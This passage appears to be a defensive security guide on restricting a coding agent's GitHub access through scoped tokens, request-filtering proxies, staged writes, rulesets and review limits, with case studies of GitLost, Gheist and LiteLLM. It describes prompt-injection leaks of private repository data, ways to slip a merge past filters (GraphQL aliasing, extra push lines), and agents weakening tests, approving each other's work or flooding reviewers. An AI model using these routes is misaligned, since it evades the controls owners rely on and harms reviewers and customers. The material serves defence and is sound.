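The measure doesn't account for permissions, so a token that can only read billing has the same score as one that can delete it. Weighting the permissions can partly correct this. If writing has a weight of 3, administration has a weight of 9, and only the most powerful permission in each token counts, a day-long administrative token for all forty repositories scores 8,640 and the one-hour billing token scores 3. The measure also treats every repository as equally important, although billing may matter more to the company than the other 39 together.

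A short token lifetime doesn't limit how quickly an agent can do damage or how long the effects last. An agent can merge a bad commit in the first second after receiving a token, and the commit stays in main after the token expires. Shorter lifetimes help most when a thief finds an old token in a log or a forgotten file, but they do almost nothing about a harmful request that the agent sends while its token is valid.

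## Checking each write before it reaches the service

The token in the sample policy still allows much more than a date fix. Besides merging, the agent can push to any unprotected branch, change the payment code as well as the date-parsing code, and open fifty pull requests instead of one. To prevent this, a program has to read each request before GitHub acts on it and check details that GitHub's permissions don't cover, such as the branch name or the list of changed files. A proxy does this while the agent works. In a staged write, the agent only describes the change it wants, and a separate program checks the description and makes the change later.

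### A push through a proxy

Claude Code on the web is a version of Anthropic's coding agent that runs in an isolated virtual machine, with no GitHub token inside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the proxy that handles its pushes. For the billing agent, the same design would work like this:

1. The agent runs an ordinary git push. The git program in the virtual machine sends the push to the proxy with a scoped credential made for this purpose.
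2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy reads the push and checks its repository and branch. If the session may push only to agent/date-fix, the proxy refuses a push to main.
4. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push.
5. GitHub checks the token's permissions and the branch's rulesets, as it does for any push.

If malicious code in the virtual machine copies the scoped credential, it gets no GitHub token, and the proxy still refuses pushes to any branch except the permitted one.

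The third step requires more than looking at the address. Git sends every push to a repository to the same address, which ends in git-receive-pack, and puts the branch names at the start of the request's body. Each line there gives the branch's current commit, the new commit and the branch's name:

```
4f1c…  9ab2…  refs/heads/agent/date-fix
```

One push can contain several such lines, so a proxy that reads only the first could let through a change to main on the second. If the new commit ID is all zeros, the line deletes the branch. A line can also name a tag, a label teams often use to mark releases, and a new tag may start a workflow that publishes software. A proxy should accept only the expected branch and refuse everything else, including deletions and tags.

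Forced pushes, which replace a branch's history, are harder to recognise because their lines look the same as those of ordinary pushes. The proxy would need enough of the repository's history to check whether the new commit builds on the old one. A forced push does little harm on the agent's own branch, and a ruleset can block forced pushes on other branches.

Restricting which files a push can change also requires the proxy to unpack the commits and compare them with the existing code. GitProxy, from the financial industry's open-source foundation FINOS, clones the repository to work out what a push would change. But it forwards the developer's own GitHub token, so an agent using GitProxy would hold that token and might be able to bypass the proxy.

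Anthropic's protection also depends on where the agent runs. When Anthropic hosts the environment, it keeps the user's GitHub credentials encrypted on its own servers and attaches them there. A company that runs the sessions on its own machines must supply the git credentials itself, so the agent may have access to them.

### Filtering calls by method and path

Checking the branch on each push doesn't prevent a merge, because the agent can request one through GitHub's API without using git. The proxy has to check API calls too. Each call to GitHub's REST API has a method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting, and a path that names the repository and the operation. A filter can compare both with a list.

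NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* traces such a call through OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. The agent tries to create a file called hello_world.py by sending a PUT request to a path under /repos. HTTPS normally hides the path from everything between the agent and GitHub, so OpenShell's proxy ends the encrypted connection and reads the request. The default policy allows only reading from GitHub, so the proxy refuses the call and logs the method, path, policy and reason. The user can then change the policy, and the new rules take effect without restarting the agent.

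For the billing agent, if the organisation's name were acme, the filter could make these decisions:

| Method and path | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GET /repos/acme/billing/… | Read code and discussions | Allow |
| POST /repos/acme/billing/pulls | Open a pull request | Allow if the target branch is main |
| POST /repos/acme/billing/issues/52/comments | Comment on pull request 52 | Allow |
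| PUT /repos/acme/billing/pulls/52/merge | Merge pull request 52 | Refuse |
| PUT /repos/acme/billing/contents/… | Write a file straight to a branch | Refuse |
| PATCH /repos/acme/billing/git/refs/heads/main | Move main to another commit | Refuse |
| DELETE /repos/acme/billing | Delete the repository | Refuse |

As in the sample policy, only the allowed calls need a rule. A filter that blocked only the address for merging would miss at least two other ways to change main. A list of permitted calls is also safer when the filter and GitHub interpret an oddly spelled path differently, because it would probably refuse the call, while a list of forbidden calls might let it through.

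A pull request's target branch is in the request body, so the rule for opening one has to check the body as well as the path.

NVIDIA's reference policy is much looser than this, because it allows every method on every path below the chosen repository. With a token that has enough permissions, the agent could merge, add collaborators or edit rulesets. NVIDIA suggests having a coding agent draft the new policy from the logged refusal and reviewing the draft before applying it. A reviewer who checks only that the push now works would miss these powers.

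The example may have another gap. Its list of addresses that Python may contact to install packages includes GitHub's API, with no rules about method or path. In the tutorial, the agent also has the real token inside the sandbox, so unless another rule restricts Python, a script could use that token to make calls that the filter refuses from other programs. A team that adapts this policy should test the same forbidden call from every program the agent can run.

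### Why GraphQL defeats a path filter

GitHub's other interface, GraphQL, uses a single address for almost everything. The body of the request determines the operation. These two requests have the same method and path, although one reads a title and the other merges a pull request:

```graphql
query {
  repository(owner: "acme", name: "billing") {
    pullRequest(number: 52) { title }
  }
}

mutation {
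  mergePullRequest(input: { pullRequestId: "PR_abc123" }) {
    pullRequest { merged }
  }
}
```

A path filter must therefore allow both or block both. Blocking both is safest, but it breaks common tools, including GitHub's command-line program, gh, which uses GraphQL. The agent would then have to open its pull request through the REST interface.

ghp, a proxy that issues its own short-lived tokens to agents, blocks GraphQL for any token restricted to particular repositories, because one GraphQL request can span several. For a token restricted only by permission, it forwards GraphQL requests without checking the permissions. An agent with a read-only ghp token of this kind could merge a pull request through GraphQL if the credential behind the token allowed it. A developer who tested the token only through REST would find that it worked as intended.

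NVIDIA's proxy reads the request's body instead. Its example policy allows all queries, which only read data, and three kinds of mutation, which change it: creating an issue, updating an issue and adding a comment. It also explicitly forbids deleting a repository, deleting a branch and weakening a branch's protection. Merging isn't on the allowed list, so the policy should stop a merge through GraphQL, even though its REST rule allows the same merge. To let the agent open pull requests with gh, someone would have to add the mutation for creating them.

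A filter that only searches the request body for permitted names could accept a mutation that isn't permitted, because GraphQL lets the sender rename a result. For example, "addComment: mergePullRequest(…)" merges a pull request and labels the result "addComment". One request can also contain several mutations, so the filter has to check them all.

Even a correct parser can't always determine which repository a mutation would change. The merge request above contains the pull request's ID but not the name of its repository, billing. The proxy would have to look up the ID before allowing the request, or attach a token that covers only billing. The token is simpler, and it still works if the lookup code has a bug.

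### How GitHub limits its own agent

A provider can avoid much of this parsing by offering the agent only a few operations. GitHub does this with its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which can't run git push itself and can use the credential only for simple pushes. GitHub says the agent can push to only one branch. If a developer mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch for it with a name that starts with copilot/.

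The restrictions continue after the push. Copilot can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. By default, workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access approves the run, although a repository can be set to skip this approval. GitHub also stops the person who asked Copilot for the pull request from approving it, so a required review has to come from someone else.

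A company that builds its own broker should check that last point in particular. If the broker opens pull requests under an app's name, GitHub may treat the developer who set the task as an independent reviewer. That developer could then ask for a change and give the only approval that change needs.

Anthropic and GitHub similarly restrict which branch an agent can write to, but GitHub can add rules about reviews and workflows because it runs both the service and the agent. An outside proxy can imitate some of these rules by refusing calls, but it needs rulesets for the rest.

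### A staged write, step by step

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on GitHub Actions, the service that executes workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* points out that all the programs in an ordinary workflow run share a machine and can often read each other's credentials. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an April 2026 report by security researchers that malicious comments and titles could make three popular agents on GitHub Actions reveal their tokens. This risk is a good reason to keep tokens out of an agent's environment.

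GitHub's design assumes that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The agent therefore runs in a container without credentials, and other containers hold the keys for reading GitHub and for calling the language model. Nothing in the agent's job has permission to write to the repository. A date fix would go through these steps:

1. **Reading.** The agent reads the bug report and the code, edits its local copy, runs the tests and commits the result.
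2. **Recording.** The agent calls a tool named create_pull_request with a title and a description. The tool checks that the call has the right form and adds it to a file. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
3. **Handing over.** When the agent finishes, GitHub stores this file together with a patch, which is a list of the exact lines the agent's commits add and remove.
4. **Analysis.** A separate job examines the description and the patch for signs of prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code.
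5. **Checking.** If the analysis finds nothing, a job with write permission checks the proposal against the owner's limits and cleans its text.
6. **Writing.** The same job applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository, pushes a new branch and opens the pull request.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the job to check the proposal's form, then the number of operations, then the text and links, and then the target repository. The job may call GitHub only after those checks pass, so a proposal that fails has no partial effect.

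The analysis in step 4 is the least certain part. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it normally uses the same AI engine as the agent. An attacker who can influence the patch can also put text in it for the analysing model to read. The model may well miss a subtle flaw in a date calculation too. Owners can add conventional scanners or turn the analysis off. If the analysis crashes, GitHub blocks the write.

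The checks in step 5 are ordinary code and don't depend on a model's judgment. One of them addresses a problem much like Hardy's confused deputy. If bug report 52 starts the run and the owner allows the agent to comment, the comment goes to report 52 by default. The write job takes the number from the event that started the run and ignores any number the agent supplies. A malicious instruction in the report can therefore change the comment's text but not its destination.

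Someone may have changed the main branch while the agent was working. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the write job first tries to apply the patch to the latest version of the branch. If the changes conflict, the job applies the patch to the version the agent started from, and GitHub shows the conflict on the pull request for a person to resolve. The agent can't resolve it because its job has already ended.

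### Limits on the proposed change

The owner sets the limits in the workflow's configuration. For the date fix they could be:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    base-branch: main
    draft: true
    allowed-files:
      - src/dates/**
      - tests/dates/**
    max-patch-files: 10
    max-patch-size: 50        # kilobytes
    protected-files: blocked
```

With these settings, the agent can propose only one pull request per run, which must be a draft targeting main. The pull request can change at most ten files, all in the two date folders. Most of these limits cannot be set on any GitHub token.

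The default limit is one pull request per run. If an agent proposes five when the limit is three, the specification requires the write job to reject all five, because it can't determine which three the owner would want. The default limits for a patch are 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes. The agent can choose a different target branch only if the owner has listed permitted branches.

By default, GitHub also refuses changes to certain protected files, wherever the owner has allowed the agent to work. They include:

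- lists of the outside packages a program uses, since a changed entry could bring in malicious code
- everything in the .github folder, which contains the workflows
- files with instructions for agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md
- CODEOWNERS, the file that determines who has to review which code

Withholding "Workflows" wouldn't stop an agent from adding a malicious package or rewriting the instructions that the next agent will read.

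The default can block legitimate changes. If an outdated library caused the date bug, the right fix might be to change one line in requirements.txt, and GitHub would reject the patch. The owner can have the write job open an issue for a person to handle instead. The list of allowed files is a separate check, so it would also have to include requirements.txt.

### What an owner can still enable

The configuration determines how narrow a staged write is. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists several dozen operations that an owner can turn on, from adding labels to starting other workflows. The built-in operations include merging, which is still experimental, but not deleting a repository, changing a ruleset or adding a collaborator.

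GitHub allows a merge only if the pull request has passed its required checks and reviews and the target branch has an open pull request of its own. The write job always refuses to merge into the default branch or any protected branch. An agent could merge the date fix into a branch named release/1.0 if that branch had an open pull request into main, but a person would still have to decide whether release/1.0 goes into main.

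If an owner lets the agent submit reviews, it can also approve pull requests unless the configuration limits it to comments, as GitHub recommends. If main requires one approval and a colleague has turned on auto-merge, the agent's approval might be enough to trigger the merge. The merge restrictions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent never asks to merge.

The other option, also experimental, lets an agent approve workflow runs that are waiting for a person. It requires a token that the owner supplies separately, and it works only for workflows the owner has named and pull requests that don't change protected files. It still removes a human check that exists because the code may be malicious, so the billing agent shouldn't have it.

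Owners can also write their own jobs and offer them to the agent as tools. These jobs have whatever permissions the owner gives them, so an owner could, with some effort, build a tool that deletes repositories. What the agent can do therefore varies between installations of the same product, and anyone assessing one has to read its configuration and any custom jobs.

### Choosing between a token, a proxy and a staged write

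| | Minted token | Proxy | Staged write |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A GitHub token that works for up to an hour | At most a credential for the proxy | No credential that can write |
| What the team can restrict | Repositories and permissions | Also branches, operations and, with more work, files | Also the number, size and content of the changes as a whole |
| Delay | One request at the start | A little on every request | Until the agent has finished and the checks have run |
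| Upkeep | A policy for each kind of task | Rules that follow changes in git, REST and GraphQL | A program for each kind of write, unless the provider supplies it |
| If the broker stops working | Existing tokens work until they expire, but no new task can start | The agent loses access to GitHub immediately | GitHub stays unchanged, and the proposal waits or fails |

A minted token is the best choice if its permissions match what the agent may do, as they do for most reading tasks and for an agent that pushes to a fork. A minted token is also reasonable if a ruleset protects main and the team accepts that the agent can write to other branches. In both cases, the agent can use git, gh and any other tool unmodified, and the team has little code to maintain.

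A proxy suits an agent that has to respond to results from GitHub as it works. When a test fails after a push, the agent can read the result, correct the code and push again within a minute or two. With a staged write, the agent learns only that the tool has recorded its proposal. A new run has to make any correction a reviewer later requests, and pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows don't start the repository's automatic tests unless the owner sets that up. A proxy is also the only one of the three that can be added to a service such as Railway without redesigning the agent's work, since Railway's tokens can't exclude deletion.

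Because of that flexibility, a proxy has to interpret every request correctly, even when an agent that has been refused rephrases the call, switches to GraphQL or tries another program. With staged writes, the agent gets a short list of forms to fill in, and the checks cover the whole change at once. That makes staged writes better for agents that read text from strangers, work without supervision and finish with a few predictable changes.

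The billing agent could reasonably use either a staged write or a proxy. If it runs overnight on bug reports from customers, a staged write is safer, and a delay of several minutes hardly matters. If a developer is working with it and wants corrections straight away, a proxy is more practical.

With either method, the program that does the writing should still use a minted token limited to the billing repository and the two permissions, so that a mistake in the program's rules can't lead to the repository being deleted.

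## What an agent limited to pull requests can still do

A broker that works as intended lets the billing agent only push to its own branch, open a pull request and comment. GitHub may still run the agent's code before anyone has read it. The agent's comments may reveal private information, a colleague may merge a harmful change, and a stream of pull requests may exhaust the reviewers. The settings that limit these harms are mostly in the repository, so whoever builds the broker also has to check how the company has configured GitHub.

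### Code that runs before review

A push can start a workflow, and the workflow may have access to secrets, such as cloud keys, that the agent's own token can't reach. In autumn 2026 attackers exploited this in a campaign that the security company Wiz named Gheist. According to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted using tokens from over 850 compromised accounts. Their tool pushed a branch with a new workflow file to every repository it found that a token could open. The push started the workflow, which exposed the repository's secrets to the attackers without anyone having to merge the branch.

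Gheist used stolen tokens, not agents, but a hijacked agent with permission to push workflow files could do the same.

Whether the malicious workflows ran depended on where the repository was hosted and whether it was public. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held workflow runs that look malicious until someone approves them, but only in public repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that every public run Wiz examined was still held. Wiz saw the workflows finish in private repositories and on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves. Private repositories may also contain more to steal. SC Media's *GitHub tokens used to breach cloud environments* cites a Wiz finding that 73% of organisations store cloud credentials in GitHub's workflow secrets.

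The billing repository is private, so the team can't rely on this hold and has to set up its own limits.

Withholding the "Workflows" permission would have blocked the Gheist pushes, because every Gheist branch added a workflow file and GitHub rejects such a push from a token without that permission. But a campaign that began on 10 November shows that this isn't enough. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories and test their access. Their malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories. Sometimes they put it in a workflow file, and sometimes they set it to run when the project's packages were installed, which many existing workflows do. An agent needs only "Contents" write permission to make the second kind of change, or to rewrite a test that a workflow runs.

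By default, workflows triggered by GitHub's own agent, Copilot, need approval before they run. GitHub warns that turning this requirement off may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

A company's own agent may be able to start workflows when it pushes code. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, anyone with write access can start them by default, but administrators can limit this to listed people and apps. If the billing team lists its developers but not the broker's app, the agent can push code without starting a workflow. The feature is still in public preview and has a trial mode that shows what a rule would block.

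The agent then has to wait for a developer to start the tests, so it loses the quick feedback that makes a proxy attractive. The developer also has to judge whether the code is safe to run. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) recommends checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow folder, which permissions the run requests and whether it executes unfamiliar code. If the branch comes from an agent, the developer should also read any changes to tests and package lists.

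GitHub's approval controls aren't a complete defence. ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI* describes GhostAction, a similar campaign that the security company GitGuardian tracked. In August and September, the controls stopped most of its runs, but the attackers still stole 26 secrets from 13 repositories. Revoking a token also doesn't remove what someone pushed with it, and the attackers reused 92 malicious workflows that nobody had deleted since 2025.

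**Keeping secrets from unreviewed branches** is probably the most useful of these limits, because malicious code can't steal a secret that GitHub doesn't give it. GitHub lets a team store secrets in an environment, such as "production", and choose which branches can use it. If only main can use production, a workflow running on agent/date-fix can't get the production secrets. Without a branch restriction, an environment offers much less protection, and one version of the Gheist tool collected environment secrets too.

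The branch restriction on production should name `main` exactly. When a pull request starts a workflow, GitHub checks the reference the workflow runs on, not the name of the proposed branch, according to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). But a workflow started by a push runs on the pushed branch, so if production accepts any branch whose name starts with `release/`, an agent that can create such a branch may be able to reach the keys.

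Some workflows sign in to a cloud service with an identity token from GitHub instead of a stored key. In the Gheist campaign, workflows on planted branches used such tokens to assume companies' AWS roles. The token can include the branch name, so a company can configure each role to accept only workflows running on main.

Tests that need a credential are harder to protect, but the team can give them a key to a test account with no real customer data. The machine that runs the tests also matters, because one version of Gheist searched companies' own machines for credentials. GitHub recommends running Copilot on GitHub-hosted machines, which start fresh for each session, or on similarly short-lived machines if a company uses its own.

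A team that has its agent push to a fork should look for workflows triggered by the pull_request_target event. Unlike ordinary workflows for forks, these get the original repository's token and secrets, and any code they run from the fork can use them. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard step for downloading code so that it refuses the most common forms of this mistake. It also set 2 December as the date to start blocking the event by default in public repositories. A private repository like billing still needs its own rule to block it.

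### Comments that reveal private information

An agent can also leak information without running any code. In July 2026 Noma Labs, Noma Security's research arm, disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, the staged-write system described earlier. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider needed only to post one issue in an organisation's public repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the issue contained instructions for the agent, and the agent then revealed confidential information in a public comment.

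The attack relied on the owner having allowed the agent to read the organisation's private repositories and comment on public issues. GitHub's check on a comment's destination doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent is allowed to comment on the issue that started the run. A scanner for leaked keys may not help either, since text from a private repository needn't contain any.

News reports describe the flaw differently. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’: researchers tricked GitHub’s AI agent into leaking private repos* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix it, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. Both can be true, since GitHub can't guarantee that a language model will ignore malicious instructions, but the owner can avoid giving the agent private information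 that it might publish.

Pull requests can leak information in the same way. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier attack of this kind and uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The elastic scheme by Parkinson and colleagues does not allow this combination.

A broker's designer can therefore test a policy by comparing who can read the agent's sources with who can read its output. Let R be the set of repositories the agent can read during a session, and W the set of places where it can write. The agent can't reveal a repository to anyone new through those places if

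readers(w) ⊆ readers(r), for every w in W and every r in R

Everyone who can see the agent's output must already have access to everything the agent can read. This condition holds if twelve people can read a billing repository and the agent reads and writes only there. If the agent can also read a payroll repository open to only four of the twelve, a comment in the billing repository could reveal payroll data to the other eight. If it can also comment on a public repository, it could reveal data from both repositories to anyone.

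The condition applies to the whole session. Giving the agent one token to read payroll and another to comment in public doesn't help, because the model can copy what it reads in payroll into a public comment. The broker has to consider every token it has issued to the session, along with any other private sources the agent can reach, such as a chat channel.

The solution is to let the billing agent read only the billing repository. If the date bug is in a public library, a separate session with no access to billing should propose the fix there. A person may first have to remove customer details from the bug report.

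Restricting whose text the agent reads makes an attack harder. GitHub prevents Copilot from seeing comments by people without write access, and it removes hidden text from issues. But an agent that fixes customers' bugs has to read what customers write, and a colleague who copies a customer's report into an issue may copy a malicious instruction with it.

Narrow read access doesn't protect secrets in the billing repository, including any keys left in its history, from people who can read it. If the company later makes the repository public, the agent's old comments become public too.

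### Harmful changes that pass review

If nobody has to approve the date fix, an agent with "Contents" write permission may be able to merge it. A ruleset on main prevents this, but GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that private repositories need a paid plan to use one. A company without such a plan needs a proxy, a staged write or a fork instead.

For billing, the ruleset could include:

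- a pull request with two approvals for every change
- approval from a code owner for sensitive files
- dismissal of approvals when the proposed changes are different from those the reviewer approved
- a short list of people who can dismiss reviews
- passing tests, with results accepted only from a named app
- an empty bypass list.

GitHub counts approvals from reviewers with write permission, and an agent may have that permission. If one agent writes code and another reviews it, the two might meet a one-approval requirement without any person reading the change. *CyberDual* (2026) found that AI reviewers can miss bugs that an attacker plants during ordinary maintenance, so an agent's approval shouldn't replace a person's.

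GitHub can require approvals from up to fifteen teams, each for chosen files or folders. The billing team can create a GitHub team with only human members and require two approvals from it for every file. Even if the developer who asked for the fix gives one approval, someone else has to give the other. A second approval takes more of the reviewers' time, so the company may prefer to require only one in less important repositories.

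A company can assign code owners to particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to those files. This is useful for the payment code and for the files that give agents their instructions. If a file has several owners, one approval is enough, so an agent shouldn't be an owner. The file that lists the owners needs an owner too.

**Who can dismiss a review.** When a colleague requests changes, the pull request can't be merged until that colleague approves it or someone dismisses the review. By default, anyone with write permission can dismiss it if the reviewer isn't available, so an agent with a minted token might be able to remove the objection to its own work. Since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026), a ruleset can name the people, teams and apps allowed to dismiss reviews, and the broker's app shouldn't be among them.

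**Changes after approval.** An agent could get a harmless fix approved and then push different code to the same branch. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of attackers who add dangerous code just before a merge, and recommends dismissing approvals after new commits. GitHub also offers a milder rule that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push, but considers dismissal safer if someone might add unapproved code to an approved pull request.

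Anyone with write permission can mark a test as passed unless the ruleset names the app that must report the result. The attackers in the November campaign forged results to get past branch protection. Naming the app prevents forgery, but the agent can still weaken a test so that bad code passes. Reviewers should read changes to tests as carefully as changes to the program.

A repository's ruleset can exempt certain roles, teams and apps from its rules. A company might, for example, exempt the app that publishes its releases so that each release doesn't need approval. If the broker uses the same app, the agent gets the exemption too, so the broker needs its own app.

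A second ruleset can protect the other branches, which matters if the agent has a minted token and no proxy checks its pushes. The ruleset would block creating, updating or deleting any branch whose name doesn't start with agent/. The developers would be on its bypass list so they could work normally, but they would still need approvals for main, because bypassing one ruleset doesn't exempt them from another. A similar ruleset for tags can stop the agent from starting a release.

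### How well people review agents' work

Rulesets can require an approval but can't ensure that the approver reads the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by people and 31% by both, so people took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

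This doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect agents in particular. Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories:

| | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With a person among the reviewers | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that only direct an agent or automated tool | 34% | 6% |

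People took part about equally often in both groups, but a third of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent or another tool. The remaining comments include both detailed feedback and remarks like "thanks", which the study put in the same category. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

The share of pull requests with review records varies greatly between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found records for 5.4% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those by Copilot. Some research suggests that agents' code gets more attention than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more corrections.

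In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were merged slightly faster than people's, and those by four of the five agents received more comments on average. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same dataset can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which agents and repositories they include. A fast merge might reflect a good change or a careless reviewer.

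These studies count reviews, comments and delays, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its reviewers would catch a harmful change. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an automated scan of 675 pull requests for security weaknesses. The scanner found possible weaknesses in 11.1% of the accepted pull requests by Cursor, a coding agent, and 20.0% of the rejected ones. Reviewers may have filtered out some of the problems, but they accepted others. The scanner can raise false alarms, and a deliberate attack may be harder to spot than an accidental weakness.

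A second reviewer helps only if they make their own judgment. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 in 100 harmful changes. Both will miss about 9 of the 100 if they work independently, but still 30 if the second simply trusts the first.

### Too many pull requests

Agents can also make reviewers less careful by giving them too much to read. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, but a person still takes about as long to review each one. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence linking AI-generated contributions to greater pressure on open-source reviewers.

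GitHub (2026) introduced a limit on how many pull requests a user can have open at once in a repository in June 2026. In August it let organisations set the limit across all their repositories. The limit applies only to users without write access, so it wouldn't restrict a billing agent that pushes directly to the billing repository. It could restrict an agent that works from a fork, but draft pull requests don't count towards the limit.

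The broker therefore needs its own limit, which the team can base on how much it can review. If new pull requests arrive no faster than the team reviews them, and the team takes them in order, then

waiting time = open pull requests ÷ pull requests reviewed per day

Suppose the team can review eight of the agent's pull requests a day. If the agent opens ten a day without a limit, the queue grows by two every day. Once forty are open, a new one waits five days. To keep the wait to about a day, the broker should refuse to open another while eight are waiting.

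The broker should count draft pull requests toward the limit and add up the pull requests from all the agent's sessions. A limit of one per run doesn't help much if forty bug reports start forty runs. The company may also need a limit for the whole organisation, because a limit of eight in each of forty repositories still allows 320 pull requests.

A hijacked agent could fill the queue with useless pull requests and crowd out useful fixes, so a person should be able to close those pull requests and stop the agent. The agent could also flood a single pull request with comments or new commits, so comments and commits need separate limits.

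| Harm | Limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed code steals secrets | Withhold "Workflows", require approval before runs and restrict secrets to main | Existing workflows can run changed tests, and an approver may miss malicious code |
| A comment or pull request reveals private information | Let the agent read only what everyone who sees its output can already read | It can repeat secrets from the same repository, which may later become public |
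| The agent changes other branches or tags | Use rulesets that allow it to write only to its own branches | Someone may give its app an exemption |
| An agent approves another agent's work | Require approvals from a team with only human members | People may approve without reading |
| A harmful change passes human review | Require two approvals, use code owners and dismiss approvals after changes | Both reviewers may miss the problem |
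| Too many pull requests exhaust reviewers | Have the broker limit open pull requests, including drafts | Useless proposals can keep out useful ones |

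## Protecting the broker and testing what it refuses

All the limits described so far depend on the broker, which makes it an obvious target. It holds the credentials that many agents rely on, so an intruder who breaks into it may get far more than they could by hijacking a single agent. Anyone who proposes a broker has to explain why keeping those credentials in one place is better than leaving them scattered.

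### What happened to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is a natural test case because companies store their keys for many AI providers in LiteLLM so that their applications don't each need a copy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers uploaded two malicious versions on 24 March to the public index programmers use to install Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes.

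The attackers did this without breaking into anyone's gateway. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that they had first planted code in Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build process installed Trivy automatically, and the altered scanner stole the tokens for publishing LiteLLM. A broker also runs other people's code close to its keys. LiteLLM says customers who used its official Docker image were unaffected because the image installs only specific, pinned versions of the packages it needs. A broker can easily take the same precaution.

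The security firm Hudson Rock later obtained 153 gigabytes of the stolen data and traced 118,829 files to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, reached a similar number but stressed that it counts exposed organisations, not confirmed breaches. SOCRadar adds that the thefts began with Trivy five days earlier, so they did not all come through LiteLLM. The traced files came from build machines where companies had left long-lived credentials. The March attack is therefore at least as strong an argument against scattering credentials across machines as against gathering them in one place, and Hartman uses it to argue for brokers.

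A second attack, in October 2026, is harder for supporters of brokers to explain away. LiteLLM had built an experimental Agent Platform, which, according to BestHub's *LiteLLM Agent Platform*, gives an agent a placeholder and swaps in the real key outside the agent's environment. LiteLLM had set up its own copy to open pull requests, the same job as the billing agent's. The GitHub token behind it belonged to the organisation's owner, and nobody had narrowed it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* gives the sequence from LiteLLM's own analysis:

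1. On 27 May a configuration file containing the platform's master key went into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform and take the owner's token, which opened every LiteLLM repository on GitHub.
3. The attacker pushed commits that started workflows built to steal secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers.
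4. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. People downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times.

According to an early account in IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection before replacing a workflow. LiteLLM later corrected parts of its first statements, so that detail may not be exact, but "Administration" write permission does make it possible to switch off branch protection.

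The platform hid the token from its agents, but an attacker still got it. If LiteLLM had given the platform an app with write access only to "Contents" and "Pull requests" on a few repositories, the attacker could still have pushed code there and perhaps started workflows, but wouldn't have had an owner's rights over everything else.

Gateways also have ordinary bugs. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes one that let users with read-only accounts reach administrative functions, and LiteLLM (2026) lists another in the code that checks users' keys. Encrypting the stored credentials doesn't help much against an intruder who controls the gateway. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, such an intruder also gets the decryption key.

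### Limiting what an intruder gets

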